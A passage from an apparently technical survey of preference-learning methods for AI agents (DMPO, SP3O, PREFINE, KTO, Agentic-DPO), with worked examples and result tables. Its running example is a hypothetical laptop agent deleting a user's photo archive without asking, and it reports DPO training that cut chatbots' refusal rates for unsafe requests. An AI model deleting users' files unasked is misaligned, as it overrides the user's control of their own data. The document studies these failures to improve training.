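The derivation above treats a whole run as one very large choice. It is tempting to apply it to each action instead, because that is how the agent acts. For a single step, the formula gives

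$$r(h_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}+\beta\log Z(h_t)$$

Now Z depends on the history. The positive laptop run includes a history in which the user has answered a question, while the negative run includes one in which the photos are gone. Adding up the steps therefore leaves different Z terms for each run, which do not cancel.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, conclude from this that ordinary DPO does not suit tasks with many turns. This appears to contradict Xiong and colleagues, who found the loss exact in deterministic environments. The difference depends on what the left-hand side means. If it is the immediate reward for one step, the Z terms remain. If it is the long-term value of the action, it includes the value of the next history, which cancels against the Z term of the following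 step. This repeats until only the shared starting value is left. Shi and colleagues' objection therefore applies to a step-by-step reading of DPO and is weaker for complete runs in a deterministic environment.

The paper's own method, DMPO, changes the penalty to compare how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there, instead of comparing the policies' choices in each situation. These frequencies, called the occupancy measure, form a single distribution over all situations and actions, so the same Z applies to all of them.

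Runs of different lengths still cause trouble. A three-step run contributes three copies of log Z and a six-step run contributes six, so three are left over. DMPO divides each run's discounted sum of rewards by the sum of its discount weights, which gives each run exactly one copy. After the environment's probabilities cancel, the loss has the same form as before, except that each step's log-ratio has a weight

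$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where T is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor. For a three-step run with γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. Even with γ close to 1 they are roughly 1, 0.67 and 0.33, so early steps always count for more. In the laptop example the first step, listing the folder sizes, is identical in both runs and has no effect. The choice between asking and deleting comes second and has a weight of 0.43. An agent that behaved well for 40 steps and then deleted the photos would receive a very weak signal about the deletion.

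Shi and colleagues compared DMPO with DPO on the ETO environments, using two base models and rejected runs that included repeated actions and meaningless text. DMPO scored higher in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.5 points out of 100. It scored lower in the other two, which were the seen ALFWorld tasks with each model, and one of those gaps was four points. DMPO's advantage was clearest with long rejected runs, which quickly reduced the performance of DPO but not of DMPO.

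Cleaning the data made a bigger difference than changing the loss. With DMPO on Llama-2, removing the degenerate rejected runs raised the WebShop score from 66.6 to 70.1 and the score on seen ScienceWorld tasks from 61.9 to 72.4. On the cleaned data, DMPO beat ETO by 3.9 points on seen ScienceWorld tasks and by less than one point on the other two tests. The best discount factor was lower for noisy data than for clean data. A lower factor gives late steps less weight, which reduces the effect of some of the noise.

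The theory behind DMPO is not fully rigorous. *SDPO* (2025), a paper on training conversational agents, objects that the derivation counts the discount twice and introduces the division by length without a rigorous proof. Dividing by length also assumes that the judge compares average reward per step instead of total reward. SDPO avoids the division by cutting segments of equal length from the two conversations. Shi and colleagues themselves describe DMPO as an approximation, because an agent cannot always reach each history as often as the formula requires. A history includes all the steps before it, so the agent cannot reach it more often than it reaches those steps.

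Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, trained a model that controls a robot arm and describes each of its subtasks in words. A second model scored how well the words matched the movements, and the researchers paired the best and worst of several attempts. They trained on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that divides the log-probability of an output by its length. SimPO has no reference policy, so it doesn't need memory for a second copy of the model.

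### Contrastive Preference Learning

If people judge segments by regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed, a policy can be learned from preferences without the assumption of a deterministic environment. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use a form of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the log-probability that the best policy gives it:

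$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

The constant α is the size of the bonus. The regret model scores a segment by the sum of its advantages, so substituting this expression gives the probability of a preference in terms of the policy alone:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=S\left(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a^1_t\mid s^1_t)-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a^2_t\mid s^2_t)\right)$$

Training raises the probability that this formula gives to people's actual choices. With α = 1 and single-step clips, if the policy asks about the photos with probability 0.2 and deletes them with probability 0.7, the predicted chance that the user prefers the clip with the question is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or 22%. Training on the user's choice of that clip raises this chance.

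The policy's probabilities already add up to one in every state, so there is no normalizing constant Z to cancel. The two segments can therefore start in different states, and the environment can be random. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO for chatbots is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start from the same state.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version of the method that adds a reference policy by replacing log π with log(π/π_ref). Without discounting, this version has the same loss as trajectory-level DPO. That loss is therefore exact if either the judge goes by return and the environment is deterministic, or the judge goes by regret. In the example of the user at lunch, an outcome check would mark the agent down for the lack of a reply, while someone judging by regret would not. Labels from outcome checks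 are therefore riskier in unpredictable environments.

With limited data, many policies fit the labels equally well. Suppose the preferred segment has a log-probability of −2 and the rejected one −4. If both fall by 3, the difference and the loss stay the same, but the policy now puts more probability on actions that nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by multiplying the rejected segment's log-probability by a factor below one. With a factor of 0.5 and α = 1, the same fall raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.70.

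The experiments tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a drawer. The data were 2,500 runs per task from policies that succeeded about half the time, cut into segments of 64 steps. A program labelled the segments by regret, using a policy that always succeeded. The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning to the recorded data.

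Contrastive Preference Learning outperformed P-IQL on five of the six tasks when each segment appeared in only one comparison and the policy received exact measurements of the scene. With camera images instead, the two methods performed about equally, but Contrastive Preference Learning trained in 10.2 hours compared with 16.5 for P-IQL and used less than a quarter of the parameters. More comparisons per segment generally helped it more than they helped P-IQL. The labels followed the same model of preference that the method assumes, so these tests do not show how well it learns from human labels.

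In a smaller test on simulated walking and hopping robots, Hejna and colleagues used human preferences from an earlier study, 100 or 500 per dataset. They first trained a model to predict the person's choices, then used it to label many more pairs. The earlier study's method, Preference Transformer, learns a reward model and applies reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Human labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
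|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert runs | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, runs from training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert runs | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, runs from training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The method did very well on one dataset and very poorly on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the poor result arose because a single person labelled that dataset using rules planned in advance, which may not match regret. If so, the method's performance is sensitive to how people judge trajectories.

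### SP3O: a policy gradient from segments

SP3O, the 2026 method from Assmus and colleagues, also handles random environments and segments that start in different places, but it assumes that judges consider how the agent they are watching will continue. It does not turn the policy into a score. Instead, it estimates how a change in the policy would affect the expected return, and repeats the following steps:

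1. The current policy, which becomes the reference policy for this round, produces a batch of runs. The algorithm cuts them into segments and pairs the segments at random.
2. Several judges compare each pair. Their votes give an estimate D of the difference in score, as described in the previous section.
3. The algorithm increases the average over pairs of

$$D\;\prod_k\frac{\pi(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}\;\prod_k\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)}$$

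Here π is the policy being updated and π_old is the policy just before the update. The algorithm makes the actions in the first segment more probable if D is positive and less probable if D is negative. It then uses the same pair in the opposite order, so both segments contribute.

The products can become extreme, so the algorithm limits the benefit from moving any step's ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. Even if every ratio stays within those limits, the product can reach 38 for a 20-step segment and about 9,100 for a 50-step segment. Assmus and colleagues prove that when the segments come from the current policy and the scores are accurate, the update points in the same direction as one calculated from full returns.

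The researchers compared SP3O with Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh runs, on three simulated robots. As runs became longer, SP3O's performance held steady or improved on all three, while Online DPO's got worse on two and improved on the third. In a second test, they trained an older language model to write less toxic text and had a classifier compare either sentences or whole passages. SP3O reduced toxicity more than Online DPO for the same distance from the original model. Longer passages made SP3O learn faster and Online DPO learn more slowly.

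The method needs a very large number of labels. The robot experiments used 50 simulated answers per pair. For runs of 1,000 steps cut into 20-step segments, the design uses 2,250 pairs in each of 100 updates, which requires more than 11 million answers. Assmus and colleagues accept that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain, such as those with an AI judge.

### PREFINE: making an existing policy safer

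The methods so far teach an agent to do a task well. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that already does its task well but takes risks, such as a simulated robot that runs too fast. It retrains the policy on 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones, without further practice in the environment.

DPO compares two actions in the same state, but two recordings of a moving robot almost never contain exactly the same state. PREFINE therefore pairs each recorded action with the action the current policy would take in that state. In a safe run, the recorded action is preferred and the policy's action is rejected. In an unsafe run, these labels are reversed. Each pair contributes a DPO loss for that single state, and the safe runs also contribute an imitation term, −λ log π(a⁺ | s), which keeps their actions probable.

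The labels are assigned without checking whether the policy's suggestion is worse than the action in the safe run, or better than the one in the unsafe run. Verma and colleagues estimated how often the labels were contradictory. During the first 200,000 training steps, the share fell from about 70% to 62% on one running robot and fell from 54% to 38% on a walking robot. Taking the missing action from the most similar recorded state, where there was one, gave even more contradictions.

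The method still worked on most of the 12 simulated test tasks. Reward and cost are on normalized scales, and a cost above 1 exceeds the safety limit. The averages below come from the per-task results.

| Policy | Average reward | Tasks within the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.87 | 0 of 12 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 11 of 12 |
| Imitation of the safe runs | 0.57 | 6 of 12 |
| SafeDICE (imitation with a learned cost) | 0.54 | 10 of 12 |
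| Preference learning without the imitation term | 0.44 | 7 of 12 |
| CPQ (reinforcement learning with a cost penalty) | 0.15 | 10 of 12 |

PREFINE had the best balance of reward and safety, and it trained in about 1.5 hours, compared with more than 10 for SafeDICE and CPQ. It kept only about three quarters of the original policy's reward on average, although Verma and colleagues describe it as retaining that policy's performance. The loss of reward varied widely. A simulated ant kept all of its reward while its cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13, but a rolling ball lost more than half.

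The labels came from a known cost function with a threshold, so the experiments do not test people's judgements of what is safe. They do show that the method depends on imitation. When Verma and colleagues removed the imitation term and kept the DPO loss, the cost fell further, but the robot's task reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps.

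## What negative trajectories add, and when they do damage

A negative trajectory shows the agent what to avoid but not what to do instead. When training makes a rejected run less probable, other runs become more probable, but the preferred run is not always among them. Whether a negative helps or harms depends largely on which runs become more probable.

### Two pushes with one weight

The DPO loss from the previous section changes the policy's parameters in the direction

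$$\beta(1-a)\big[\nabla\log P(\tau^+\mid\pi)-\nabla\log P(\tau^-\mid\pi)\big]$$

Each ∇ term is a gradient, the change in the parameters that raises a run's log-probability fastest. The update therefore pushes the positive run's log-probability up and the negative run's down. Both pushes have the same weight, β(1 − a), where a is the probability that the policy's scores give to the correct label. This weight shrinks as the margin between the two runs grows. In the laptop example, with β = 0.1, it falls from 0.050 at the start to 0.040 once the margin reaches 0.4.

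In that example, the positive run's log-probability rose from −12 to −10 and the negative run's fell from −9 to −11. If they had ended at −14 and −15 instead, the changes would have been −2 and −6, which also differ by 4, so the margin would still be 0.4 and the loss still 0.513. But the positive run would have become about one-seventh as probable as it was before training, instead of about seven times as probable.

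*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred output's probability. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to outputs that are about as good, such as the same question about the photos in different words, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Displacement can happen with a single training example. In one experiment, three small language models were each trained with DPO on one prompt, which asked for a one-token answer on whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, while "Yes" became more likely. The update follows the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two tokens. What the vectors for "No" and "Never" share largely cancels, and the remaining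 direction can point towards "Yes".

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to make chatbots refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and the label favoured a refusal over a reply that complied. The models were already fairly cautious, so in more than 70% of pairs both replies were refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Similarly, if both laptop runs in a pair ask about the photos and one asks more politely, training on that pair might make the agent less likely to ask at all.

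Razin and colleagues also worked out which pairs cause the most displacement. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, before it predicts the next token. Let H⁺ be the sum of these lists over the preferred reply and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Their similarity score is

$$H^+\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

Models trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores always showed more displacement when the group's scores were higher. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected reply is often longer than the preferred one, because each extra token tends to add to the score's first term. This may help explain why long rejected runs did so much harm to DPO in Shi and colleagues' experiments, although nobody measured the score there.

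### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced the missing probability to the output that was already most likely, and called this the squeezing effect. It comes from how a network converts logits, its raw scores for the options, into probabilities. When training pushes down the log-probability of a rejected option, the logit of every other option v rises in proportion to its current probability π(v). The logits of likely options therefore rise most, and less likely options can lose probability even though they weren't rejected.

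Suppose the laptop agent can next delete the downloads folder (which contains the user's thesis), ask about the photos, or delete the photos. The table shows the effect of one large update against deleting the photos, applied directly to the logits.

| Situation | Delete downloads | Ask about photos | Delete photos (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected action unlikely, before | 70% | 25% | 5% |
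| Rejected action unlikely, after | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Rejected action likely, before | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Rejected action likely, after | 6% | 36% | 58% |

The update made the agent more likely to ask when deleting the photos was its usual mistake. But when the agent was already unlikely to delete the photos, the same update made it less likely to ask and more likely to delete the thesis. Negatives the current agent would rarely produce, such as old logs from another model, are therefore riskier than its own recent failures.

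Real networks share parameters between outputs, so Ren and Sutherland checked the prediction by training small chat models on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the preferred reply, the rejected reply and rephrased versions of both all became less probable. They also tracked the text formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position, and its log-probability rose from −113 to −63. This could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training, since the most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good reply.

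The weight β(1 − a) should limit the damage by shrinking once a pair is well separated. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, the weight often does not shrink enough when the rejected output was already very unlikely.

### Keeping the good run probable

A common remedy is to add an imitation term to the loss:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log P(\tau^+\mid\pi)$$

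The extra term breaks the tie between the two outcomes in the laptop example. With λ = 0.05, the total loss is 1.013 if the positive run ends at −10 and 1.213 if it ends at −14. The term also gives the upward push more weight than the downward one. PREFINE uses the same kind of term, and so does Agentic-DPO, which compares single decisions.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an imitation term prevented the drop in refusals, but removing the pairs most likely to cause displacement raised the refusal rate more. They ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Using up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusals fell again. Most of the dataset was therefore harmful to train on, although its labels were mostly reasonable. Razin and colleagues note that DPO works well for general instruction-following, where displacement may often be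 benign.

Ren and Sutherland suggest training the model to imitate both replies before DPO starts. The rejected reply is then no longer unlikely, so lowering its probability causes less squeezing. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's replies to those of a normally trained model 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges slightly preferred the normally trained model. This method suits chat, where the rejected reply is often acceptable. It is harder to recommend for an agent, because it would first teach the agent to delete the photos and then rely on DPO to reverse that training.

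### Good and bad labels without pairs

An outcome check produces no pairs when the agent fails or passes every attempt at a task, so DPO cannot use those runs. *KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single outputs labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

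KTO starts with r(τ), the same log-ratio of probabilities that DPO uses. It compares this with a baseline z, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy on average. With S again the S-shaped function, the value of a run is

$$v(\tau)=\begin{cases}\lambda_+\,S\big(\beta(r(\tau)-z)\big) & \text{if the run is good}\\ \lambda_-\,S\big(\beta(z-r(\tau))\big) & \text{if the run is bad}\end{cases}$$

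The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ₊ for good runs and λ₋ for bad ones. Training makes good runs more probable relative to the baseline and bad runs less probable. KTO has no second run to cancel DPO's constant Z, so it uses the baseline instead. Developers can adjust λ₊ and λ₋ when one kind of label is much more common. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, describes the method as robust to such imbalance.

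The S-shaped function is nearly flat at both ends, so a run whose probability is already far from the baseline has little effect on training. This limits the influence of wrong labels. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, describes the method as resilient to noise. But a correctly labelled run can also have little effect if the agent is very unlikely to produce it, and that may be the run the agent most needs to learn.

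In its original experiments on language models, KTO matched or beat methods trained on pairs, but it does not clearly solve displacement. With β = 0.1, z = 1 and both λ values set to 1, the two laptop runs have a combined loss of 0.901 if they end at −10 and −11, and 0.906 if they end at −14 and −15. This difference of 0.005 gives almost no incentive to keep the good run probable. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO suffers from displacement in practice.

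### Learning only from failures

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested training on only correct or only incorrect solutions. The models wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. One version of the training only made correct solutions more probable, and the other only made incorrect solutions less probable. Both were compared with PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), two reinforcement learning methods that use both kinds of solution. GRPO scores each attempt against others at the same task.

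The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a competition exam and much harder than MATH.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
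| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct solutions weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on mistakes alone gave almost all the improvement in single-attempt accuracy on MATH. It also kept the variety needed to solve a problem when the model has many attempts, which training on correct solutions alone reduced. The MATH results are the stronger evidence, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the methods differ by one to four problems in its last column.

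This result is compatible with the squeezing effect because the rejected solutions came from the model itself during training. The model rarely produces unlikely mistakes, so training rarely lowers their probability. When training lowers the probability of a common mistake, the other options gain probability in proportion to what they already had, as in the lower half of the laptop table. The updates also stop once the mistake stops appearing, and they are small for tokens that already have nearly all the probability, which protects basic grammar and notation.

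The method cannot give a model ideas it lacks. Zhu and colleagues describe it as refining existing knowledge and recommend their weighted version for models with strong prior ability. The Qwen models in their tests could already solve most MATH problems within a few attempts. Song and colleagues' untrained agent was much weaker, which may be why training on pairs of its own attempts made it worse.

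### Does the negative part always do the same job?

Neither a single update nor training on negatives alone shows what the negative part does when positives are present. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the two parts during ordinary training. Their method, endpoint probing, works backwards from the finished model:

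1. Train a model normally, saving copies along the way.
2. Give the finished model new prompts and record its replies, called endpoints.
3. At each saved copy, calculate the gradient of the positive part of the loss and the gradient of the negative part.
4. Multiply each of these by the gradient of the loss on the endpoints. A positive result means that the part was moving the model towards its eventual replies, and a negative result means it was moving the model away.

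Because gradients add, the two scores sum to the score for the whole update. The scores closely matched the changes that actual updates produced.

With DPO, the relative influence of the positive and negative parts depended on the prompts. On prompts like those in training, the positive part had most of the influence. On related prompts from another dataset, the positive part had more influence early in training while the negative part opposed it, and later they swapped roles. Removing the opposing part, whether the negative part early or the positive part late, reduced how often a judge preferred the model's replies. Wang and colleagues think the opposing part keeps the other from going too far.

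PPO and GRPO showed no such swap. Successful outputs consistently moved the model towards its final behaviour, while the negative part consistently pushed it away, often nearly cancelling that movement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative part keeps the model exploring, which agrees with the variety Zhu and colleagues found. However, the final behaviour is only where training happened to stop, so moving away from it could mean exploring something better or worse.

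They used these findings to adjust the weights on the positive and negative parts during training. For DPO, they shifted weight from the positive part to the negative part. For PPO and GRPO, they tried several schedules that weakened or strengthened the negative part. The adjusted methods scored higher on every model and task they tested, including a customer-service task with tools. Some of the improvement may come from having more settings to tune.

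### Finding good steps in failed runs

A failed run can contain useful steps that the preferred run lacks, and pushing down the whole run also pushes those down.

Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, looked for these steps in failed runs by GPT-4. On WebShop, GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the training tasks. In some failures it still did something the smaller agent had not learned, such as checking the next page when every product was too expensive. Their method restores the environment to evenly spaced points in the failed run and lets the smaller agent continue from each:

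- If the agent fails from an earlier point but succeeds from a later one, the expert's actions in between probably helped. The agent learns to imitate them, along with its own successful continuation.
- If it succeeds from an earlier point but fails from a later one, the actions in between probably did harm. Training leaves them out and looks for a successful way to recover from the later point.

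The resulting agent succeeded on 62% of WebShop tasks, compared with 53.6% for one that imitated only successful runs and 35.6% for GPT-4. The improvement comes from failed runs, but the training is ordinary imitation and never penalizes an action.

A single continuation can succeed or fail by luck, so some of these judgements will be wrong. The method also depends on the check at the end. If that check measures only free space, the method could treat deleting the photos as an action to imitate.

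*ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses failed expert solutions to mathematics problems without deciding which steps were good. It puts the failed solution in the model's prompt and asks the model to find the errors and solve the problem. This worked better than starting from scratch when the failed solution came from a stronger model. The model's own failures helped little, and a weaker model's failures made the results worse. The expert's solutions usually contained a longer stretch of sound reasoning before the mistake.

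At first, some of the attempts in each GRPO group include the failed solution. Their share falls to zero during training, so the model learns to solve problems without it. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.0 to 42.4. The average on three other benchmarks rose from 20.9 to 40.0, mostly because the score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, rose from 22.5 to 65.4. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25, so part of that gain may come from answering in the expected format. Bi and colleagues did not test agents that use tools.

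### Keeping several good strategies

An agent can also lose good behaviour if training concentrates on one successful run. The laptop agent could free space by deleting caches or by moving the photos to an external drive with the user's permission. If it learns only to delete caches, it will fail when there are none.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, keep alternatives alive by treating successful actions differently from failed ones. They restore a state in the middle of a successful run, have a stronger model try other actions there, and let it finish each attempt. A success paired with a failure gets the usual DPO loss. For two successes, the policy learns a target ratio between their probabilities instead of a winner. The target for successful action j is

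$$q(j)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j\mid h)^{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, if one successful action is four times as likely as another under the reference policy, it is only twice as likely under the target. Training toward this target weakens the original preference without eliminating it.

The researchers tested this on two grid-based games, BabyAI and BabaIsAI, and on WebShop. Strategy coverage in the table is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

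| Training | Average success | Strategy coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (reference policy) | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 76% | 0.40 |

DPO slightly improved success but reduced the range of strategies, while Ko and colleagues' method improved both. In BabyAI, they then took runs that had succeeded and forced a different action partway through. The agent trained with their method still reached the goal 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO. The method requires an environment that can return exactly to an earlier state, so it does not suit actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

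### Are negative trajectories needed?

Ko and colleagues tested this by training another agent to imitate only the successful actions in their data. It succeeded on 64% of tasks in the two games after the same number of training steps, and on 72% with about seven times as much training. Their full method reached 96%. But the reference policy, which had also learned only by imitating successes, averaged 86% on the same games. The comparisons may therefore have added closer to 10 points than the 24 to 32 points separating the full method from the imitation agent. ETO had a similar gain of 12 points over imitation on unseen ScienceWorld tasks.

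Imitation alone can improve safety a great deal. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate a desktop computer without using any rejected runs in *Beyond Task Completion: Training Capable and Safe Computer-Use Agents* (unrelated to the τ-bench study with the same main title). They used 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks, 460 runs in which the agent noticed a hazard such as a fake website and still finished the task safely, and 81 refusals. The table shows success on ordinary tasks in the OSWorld benchmark and attack avoidance on OS-BLIND, where ordinary instructions can lead to harm.

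| Runs imitated | Task success | Attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazard handling | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Adding both kinds of safety run, refusals and hazard handling, raised attack avoidance from 6.7% to 66.3%, and the 81 refusals account for most of the increase. An agent trained only on completed tasks has no examples of stopping, so adding a few can make a large difference. Replacing the hazard-handling runs with more refusals lowered task success by 6.5 points and did not improve attack avoidance.

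The safety score counts any run that avoids the harm, including one where the agent refuses a legitimate request or fails by accident. The agent still completed about half the ordinary tasks, so it had not learned to refuse everything. However, the score does not measure how often it completed risky tasks safely. Hazard-handling runs teach the agent to do this directly, but training on them alone raised attack avoidance only to 13.0%.

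Kang and colleagues also had to identify bad runs to leave them out. They created 914 tasks with hazards and kept 460 runs that handled the hazard and finished the task. They did not train on the discarded runs as negatives, so it remains unknown whether comparing a run that fell for a fake website with one that avoided it would have taught the agent to handle hazards better.

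## Comparing single decisions instead of whole trajectories

Both laptop runs begin by listing the folder sizes. At the second step, one agent asks about the photo archive and the other deletes it. The user's preference depends on that one choice, but the label covers the whole run, so training on it also changes how likely the agent is to delete caches or report success. Credit assignment is the task of working out which decisions made a run good or bad.

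The problem grows with the length of the run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the subject and describes agent runs of ten to more than a hundred turns. If the outcome is the only signal, one wrong tool call on the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of correct calls after it. Several recent methods therefore compare two actions in the same situation.

### What changes when two actions share a situation

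Leaving out the reference policy, DPO on a pair of whole runs tries to increase

$$\sum_t \log\pi(a_t^+\mid h_t^+)-\sum_t \log\pi(a_t^-\mid h_t^-)$$

If both actions come from the same history h, it tries to increase

$$\log\pi(a^+\mid h)-\log\pi(a^-\mid h)$$

When whole runs are compared, their identical opening steps cancel, but every action after the runs diverge counts, and training can fit the label by changing the probability of any of them. In the earlier DPO example, the gap between the two runs' log-ratios reached 4. The laptop agent could produce that whole gap by becoming 55 times less likely to report success after deleting the photos, while still deleting them just as often. If the pair contains only asking and deleting, the gap can grow only if asking becomes more likely relative to deleting.

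A shared history also removes the obstacle that Shi and colleagues found in applying DPO step by step. The normalizing constant Z(h) is the same for both actions, so it cancels.

However, comparing single actions requires knowing which one was better, and how the run ended is not enough to decide that. Song and colleagues labelled actions this way in their unsuccessful test of single-action pairs. Under that rule, listing the folder sizes is labelled good in one laptop run and bad in the other.

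Zhang defines the credit for an action a as the difference it makes compared with a stated alternative a′:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[R\mid z,a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid z,a']$$

Here z is the full state just before the decision, and R is the outcome. The same policy finishes the run after either action. The choice of that policy matters because asking about the photos is worth little if the agent then ignores the answer. Zhang proves that restoring z, trying both actions and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of Δ.

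Logs alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent asks about the photos in half of its logged runs and deletes them in the other half, and every user is satisfied. If something outside the log determined the choice, the same logs could fit two opposite cases. Deleting might have gone wrong in all the runs where the agent asked, which would make asking the better choice on average. Or asking might have gone wrong in all the runs where it deleted, which would make asking the worse choice on average.

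The decisive mistake can also come well before the end of a run. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, found that 95% of failed tool-use runs still could not be rescued after backing up one step, and 76% after backing up four. The agent's preferences were a poor guide to the better action, since at 49% of the forks it favoured a tool with a lower success rate than an available alternative.

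### The agent's own likely mistake

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, assume that the expert's action is the better one and look for the mistake the agent would probably have made in its place:

1. Imitation training on expert runs produces a first agent, and a frozen copy becomes the reference policy.
2. At each step of an expert run, the current agent proposes four next actions. The algorithm discards any that it cannot read or that match the expert's, and keeps the most probable of the rest as the negative.
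3. DPO trains the agent to prefer the expert's action, with an imitation term that keeps this action probable.
4. After a batch of updates, the agent proposes new actions, so the negatives keep up with its current mistakes.

Where the expert asks about the photos, the agent's most probable alternative may be to delete them, and training on the pair then discourages that error. If all four proposals match the expert's action, the algorithm skips the step. The agent never carries out its proposals, so this method needs no working environment and no way to undo an action.

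Two actions can also differ in ways unrelated to the decision, such as the format of a tool call. Chen and Yuille therefore write the same decision in several formats, sometimes with renamed tools, and always use the same format for both actions in a pair. They also insert an earlier mistake and its correction into some histories, so the agent practises continuing after an error.

They tested the method on τ-bench's retail tasks with three sizes of Qwen3.5 model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

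| Training | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| ETO (pairs of whole runs) | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

ETO clearly beat imitation on the two smaller models. On the largest model, its results had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across the three runs, compared with about 2 on the smaller ones. Its 20.9% average there therefore suggests that ETO was unstable on that model more than it suggests that whole-run pairs are useless. Agentic-DPO and GRPO effectively tied at 9B, since the 1.4-point difference between them is well within the variation between runs.

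Each Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as a step of imitation training, while each GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because the agent had to produce complete new runs.

Chen and Yuille then removed parts of the method on StableToolBench, a test of choosing and calling tools. These are accuracies for the 2B model, with ordinary prompts and with prompts altered in ways that should not affect the answer, such as renaming the tools:

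| Version | Ordinary prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.9% | 85.5% |
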